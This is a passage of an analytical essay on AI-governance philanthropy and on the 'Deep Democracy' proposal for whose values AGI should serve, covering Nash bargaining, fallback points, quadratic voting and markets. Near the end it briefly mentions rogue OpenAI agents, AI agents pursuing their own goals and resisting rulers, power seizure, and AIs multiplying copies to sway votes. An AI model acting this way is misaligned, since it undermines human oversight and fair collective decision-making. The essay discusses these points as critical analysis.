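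Much of this wealth is still in shares. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If a thousandth of that money went to John's five areas, they would receive $40 million a year. At Longview, John was responsible for an average of $15 million a year.

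The claim that AI philanthropy as a whole is neglected is therefore no longer convincing, but much of the money may not go to the interventions John puts first. For example, the Gates Foundation and the Ballmer Group were among funders who promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, social workers and others, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is a reasonable use of money, but it doesn't fund treaty verification. Power concentration has attracted more attention. Longview invited proposals on it in 2026, and a coalition of foundations called Humanity AI has committed $500 million to curbing AI developers' influence.

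Williams argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies. Donors who hold shares in an AI company could lose money if strict audits or limits on training reduced its value. If this influences their giving, AI governance could remain short of independent funding even while AI philanthropy grows enormously.

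People also disagree about when to give. MacAskill, John's co-author on political institutions, has argued that large donors should invest now and wait to give until an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI, because they would have more money by then and might know better how to use it. That is a good reason to delay some grants, but not those for work that takes years. Longview wanted chip mechanisms that could be ready in one to five years, and a donor who waits may be too late to fund them.

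### John's own stake

John manages a fund in the areas that the guide recommends and invites major donors to get in touch. Open Philanthropy recommended giving John's employer, the Effective Institutions Project, $400,000 over two years to raise money, advise donors, and do research and outreach on AI governance. Both John and the organisation would have less to do if donors decided that AI governance didn't need their money.

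This doesn't show that John is wrong, and the conviction seems to have come before the fund, since John was already directing grants to reduce existential risk at Longview. John's priorities have changed somewhat since then. On leaving Longview, John planned to concentrate on US AI policy, the biosecurity prize and areas that Open Philanthropy neglected. Biosecurity has remained a priority throughout, but the fund now also emphasizes international verification and the concentration of power. John may have cared about all of these earlier, since a short funding request doesn't list every priority.

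A donor who worries about John's interest in the matter can start with the standard John proposed for small donors, which was to show them cost-effectiveness estimates under different assumptions about extinction risk, future people and how much extra weight to give benefits that come sooner. Pandemic defences could probably meet that standard. It would be much harder to estimate how much another $1 million for model audits would reduce the chance of a coup, so a donor has to rely more on John's judgment there.

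## Whose values advanced AI should serve

Solving alignment would leave open whose instructions or values an AI should follow. In August 2025, John proposed aligning AGI to a process that responds to every person's whole set of values. John calls this Deep Democracy.

Anyone who wants the long-term future to go well might be tempted to align AGI to their own values. John gives three reasons why a person might not:

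- They can't, because more powerful people will build AGI without consulting them.
- They object on principle, because imposing their values on everyone would be coercive and undemocratic.
- They don't want everyone to do the same, because rival groups would race to build AGI first and destroy a lot of value in the process.

John recommends Deep Democracy to all of these people as the next-best option. But powerlessness is an odd reason to favour it, since someone with no say over AGI can't make it democratic either. The proposal has to appeal to the people who will have a say, so its success depends on their principles and their fear of a race.

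### What it adds to majority voting

Under simple majority rule, 51 per cent of voters can get everything they want and leave the rest with nothing. Under Deep Democracy, the outcome would also depend on how many people disagree and how much they care, so even very strange values would have some place in the future. No single person could dictate what happens, regardless of who built the AGI.

John also sees the proposal as a hedge against moral error. If one moral theory controls the whole future and turns out to be wrong, the world could lose almost everything of value. The loss is smaller if every theory that people believe has some influence.

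One of John's examples is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Suppose you think hedonium is 10²⁰ times more valuable than whatever people would otherwise make. A majority that doesn't care about it will make none, and by your values the future will have lost nearly everything. A compromise that devoted a thousandth of all resources to hedonium would give you only 0.1 per cent of what you hoped for, but still far more than the majority would have.

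The same arithmetic could lead powerful people to refuse the compromise. If value rises in proportion to resources, a guaranteed thousandth of the universe is worth the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of all of it. A company leader with a 10 per cent chance of total control would do a hundred times better, in expectation, by gambling than by accepting the guaranteed thousandth. John accepts that such a gamble could be worth it for someone with a lot of power, but answers that races are wasteful and that others might punish the gambler by excluding them from any later deal. But if power is already concentrated enough, nobody will be able to impose that punishment.

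John says Deep Democracy would prevent races because the outcome would be the same whoever won. That holds only if every competitor has committed to Deep Democracy and believes the others' commitments.

### The Nash bargaining rule

When a reader asked how any of this would work, John suggested Nash bargaining, a rule that picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over a fallback outcome. The fallback is called the disagreement point. If *u*ᵢ is how much person *i* values an option and *d*ᵢ is how much they value the disagreement point, the rule chooses the option that maximises

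(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

Maximising the sum of the logarithms of these gains gives the same answer. In logarithms, raising one person's gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising someone else's from 50 to 100, so the rule helps people who would otherwise get little.

The reader asked about a society in which 49 per cent of people want to spread nature, 1 per cent oppose this because wild animals suffer, and the rest don't care. Take 100 such people and let *x* be the share of the available land or planets given to nature. Each of the 49 values the outcome at *x*, and the one dissenter values it at 1 − *x*. The 50 indifferent people have to be left out, because they gain nothing from any option, and multiplying everyone's values together would then always give zero.

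If the fallback is worth zero to everyone, the rule maximises *x*⁴⁹(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 49/50, so the dissenter gets 2 per cent. The plain sum of everyone's values, 49*x* + (1 − *x*), rises until *x* = 1, so maximising it leaves the dissenter with nothing.

John expects most real disagreements to leave more room for compromise. People could spread nature without sentient animals, for example, or improve the lives of the animals in it. If such a compromise had a value of 0.99 for each of the 49 and 0.9 for the dissenter, both sides would prefer it to dividing the land.

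The rule doesn't require anyone to compare one person's feelings with another's, which John counts in its favour. Multiplying all of the dissenter's values by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the same option still wins. But this means that a dissenter who cares desperately gets the same 2 per cent as one who hardly cares, because strength of feeling only counts relative to the other things the same person wants.

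John thinks people should ideally bargain over all their values at once. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about both animals and art. Getting her way is worth 9 points to Ann on animals and 1 on art, while for Ben it is worth 1 on animals and 9 on art. If they bargain over each issue separately, they split each one evenly and get 5 points each. If they bargain over both together, Ann decides about animals, Ben decides about art, and each gets 9. John admits that a bargain over everything would be very hard to carry out.

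The rule can also waste a great deal of value by utilitarian standards. John's post described the democratic ideal as basically equivalent to preference utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the total satisfaction of people's preferences. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought who posts as finm, objected that the Nash outcome almost never maximises this total. If 1,000 people divide a resource and one of them values it a million times more than anyone else does, maximising the total means giving that person all of it. The Nash rule gives everyone an equal share, which achieves about a thousandth of the possible total.

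John agreed that the two can come "drastically far apart" and said the aim was a fair compromise between moral views. Such a compromise would also give John some control over the future, which John could use to promote utilitarian ends.

### The choice of fallback

So far, we have assumed that the fallback is worth nothing to anyone. Suppose instead that the 49 nature lovers will win a majority vote if talks fail. The Nash rule allows only options that leave everyone at least as well off as the fallback, and that vote would give the 49 everything they want. So *x* stays at 1 and the dissenter gets nothing, as under the majority rule that Deep Democracy was supposed to improve on.

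Derek Shiller, a philosophy researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, had run into this problem in practice. He and his colleagues built a "moral parliament" in which different moral views bargain over a budget. At first, if bargaining failed, each view spent its own share of the money. Often every view preferred this fallback to any compromise, so no bargain was possible. A neutral fallback of zero did produce compromises, but many of the views would have preferred their own share.

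Shiller illustrated the importance of the fallback with two moral views. The first cares about suffering everywhere, and the second cares only about what happens nearby. The numbers are each view's gains from two options, A and B:

| Fallback | Option A | Product | Option B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | 2 and 10 | 20 | 4 and 6 | 24 |
| The worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

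The rule picks B in the first case and A in the second, although the options are the same. B doubles the first view's gain when gains are measured from the status quo. When they are measured from the worst outcome, B raises that gain by only 0.02 per cent and reduces the other view's by a third. The people who care most about preventing a catastrophe therefore lose influence when the catastrophe is the fallback.

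People who are content with the fallback have little reason to compromise, so a different fallback would favour different people. Shiller pointed out that if the fallback were no future at all, it would be hard to bargain with anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to bring new people into existence.

John conceded that fallbacks are a problem, especially when many people face a large choice, and admitted they had not thought much about it. They assumed that a workable version would have to sacrifice "someone or some desideratum". They cared more about the extra weight that Nash's rule gives to people with small gains than about the rest of the set-up. But they saw that some people would have no selfish reason to take part unless everyone was guaranteed to do at least as well as the fallback.

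This is a serious concession, because self-interest was supposed to attract people who don't already believe in democracy. Another reader, MinusGix, suggested some work on bargaining under threats and thought the choice of fallback wouldn't matter much, but in Shiller's numbers it can reverse the result.

### Quadratic voting

John wondered whether quadratic voting might do better. Everyone gets a budget of credits to spend on different issues, and casting *n* votes on one issue takes *n*² credits. With 100 credits, you can cast ten votes on a single issue or five on each of four. People can cast more votes on the issues they care about most, but each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last.

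John objects that the Nash rule's logarithms give a person's strongest preferences too little extra weight over their weakest. In John's view, quadratic voting has a less elegant theory behind it, but more people understand it.

Quadratic voting also gives up the guarantee, which John considers important, that everyone's values get a place. Suppose the 50 people in the nature example hold a yes-or-no vote. If the dissenter spends all 100 credits on ten votes, the other side can win by spending one credit each. Five dissenters could cast 50 votes and beat 49 opponents who spent one credit each. So quadratic voting helps a small minority that cares intensely, as long as its opponents don't care much.

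### Is the idea too vague?

Moorhouse complained that Deep Democracy was underspecified and came close to being good by definition, since it is hard to object to a process that responds deeply to everyone, but any actual system has to make trade-offs. John replied that they liked Nash bargaining, and that quadratic voting with AI agents looking for compromises would approximate it well. They also thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained, "seems fine".

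In the nature example, with a fallback of zero, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives *x* = 0.5. One dissenter gets as much as 49 opponents combined, whereas the Nash rule gives the dissenter 2 per cent. If John is content with both rules, Moorhouse's complaint is fair, because the choice between them would matter far more to most people than the general ideal.

John lists a randomly chosen dictator as a possible mechanism because everyone has an equal chance beforehand. Among the 50 people in the example, the dissenter would have a 2 per cent chance of getting everything, which is worth the same on average as the Nash share. But 98 per cent of the time the dissenter's values would get no share, and the world would have no hedge against the winner's moral mistakes.

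In reply to Moorhouse, John said that their real question was which values should guide the future, and that they were fairly agnostic about the mechanism. That agnosticism makes the post easier to defend but less useful to anyone who has to build one.

### Whose values count

The proposal isn't neutral between values either. One reader argued that an AGI aligned to their own values would be kind to everyone, and probably kinder to animals than one that served the current values of all living humans. The reader also found the argument circular, since people who build a Deep Democracy AGI are still acting on their own values, which include democracy. John accepted that the idea presupposes values some people reject, and that it would give those people worse outcomes than they would choose. The case for the proposal is that most people would still do better than under the likely alternatives.

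The reader's view partly supports John. They thought Deep Democracy would be much better than an AGI that served whoever controlled it, and easier to achieve than persuading everyone to become utilitarian.

MinusGix regarded the proposal as effectively the same as Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an older proposal to align AI to what people would want if they knew more and reflected more carefully. The main difference is whether the process starts from people's present values or from those they would hold after learning and reflecting more. This matters a great deal for animals, because if reflection would turn most people against factory farming, the older proposal would act on that opposition now, whereas a bargain between present values might not.

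Another reader asked who gets a say. Counting only humans seems arbitrary, but if every creature capable of feeling counts, insects and worms could outweigh humanity. John replied that there is no neutral answer and that people will have to fight it out politically. Voters who care about animals could use their influence to give animals more standing. This is realistic, but animals would depend on human sympathy. So would future people, since the post proposes no seats for them like those in the upper house John and MacAskill imagined.

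### Companies and markets

Moorhouse also doubted that anyone will ever choose a single set of values for AGI. Companies train general models, adapt them for particular purposes and sell them for millions of uses. The models mostly do useful tasks that customers ask for, and customers would avoid a model that kept abandoning those tasks to pursue a moral vision.

John's proposal could involve many AIs bargaining on behalf of different people rather than a single AGI. But John shared some of Moorhouse's scepticism and expected ordinary commercial incentives to matter more than companies' experiments with public input. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes two such experiments, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as initial steps. John thought a more deliberate choice of values was more likely if one company gained a large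 lead over the others.

Moorhouse proposed trade as an alternative. Markets already respond to many people's wishes in fine detail without a central authority deciding what everyone wants. Redistribution could help people with too little money to make their wishes count. John strongly agreed that trade approximates Deep Democracy well, particularly when people are roughly equal in wealth, and said they sometimes took the idea to mean a highly redistributive free market.

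Trade works less well for things that many people want but nobody wants to pay for alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the end of factory farming as an example. Suppose 1,000 people have $100 each, and each values a dollar spent on animals at a hundredth of a dollar spent on themselves. Acting alone, each person keeps their money and gets $100 of value. If they all give it away, the animals receive $100,000, which is worth $1,000 to each person. Equal wealth doesn't solve this, because each person still does better by keeping their money while the others give. Getting everyone to give takes a tax or a binding agreement, so markets need some collective decision-making alongside them.

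### The case for keeping markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that market economies under democratic government are the best way to manage even a far future of advanced AI and space colonisation. They don't discuss Deep Democracy, but several of their arguments apply to it.

An AI that served everyone's values would first have to learn them. Goldstein and Salib, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argue that much of what people know about their own wants is tacit, and that some of it may not exist until they face real choices at real prices. People can exaggerate a rating out of ten without giving anything up, but they can't buy something without giving up something else. This is a good reason to be wary of an AI that asks for everyone's values and then calculates a compromise, but it doesn't count against John's market version.

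They are also doubtful about using AI to make bargains between groups permanent. Contracts, elections and laws already let people commit for different lengths of time, and it isn't clear why anyone would want a much stronger commitment. A Nash bargain that bound people forever would lose democracy's ability to remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies, and if its designers had picked the wrong fallback, nobody could correct the mistake. John's post doesn't say how long a bargain should last.

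Goldstein and Salib would apply the same caution to an AI that reflected on morality for the equivalent of millions of years. They favour letting it argue publicly for its conclusions but giving it no special power to impose them, and they accept that it might persuade few people.

They use a hypothetical comparison to show why a small group with good morals shouldn't seize power. The group has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would achieve half of the best possible value, so the attempt is worth 10 per cent of that value in expectation. A liberal society is certain to achieve 45 per cent. But the conclusion depends on these numbers. If the group were 95 per cent likely to succeed, the attempt would be worth 47.5 per cent, more than the liberal society would achieve. John's objection on principle would still apply, because seizing power would be just as coercive.

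The largest disagreement is over whether liberal institutions will survive. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to one institution that dominates everyone else, and note that no such institution has ever existed. History may be a poor guide, since past rulers depended on soldiers and workers whom AGI could replace. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents might have their own goals and resist a ruler too. They might, but not if they were successfully aligned to the ruler.

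Goldstein and Salib do expect liberal institutions to need large changes, especially if AIs can vote. Someone could cheaply make millions of AIs that share their opinions, so elections would go to whoever could afford the most computing power. They suggest denying votes to AIs that only act for someone else, capping AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. Deep Democracy would need similar rules. If the lone dissenter in the nature example made 49 AIs with the same values, and the bargain counted them as people, the Nash rule would cut nature's share from 0.98 to about 0.49.
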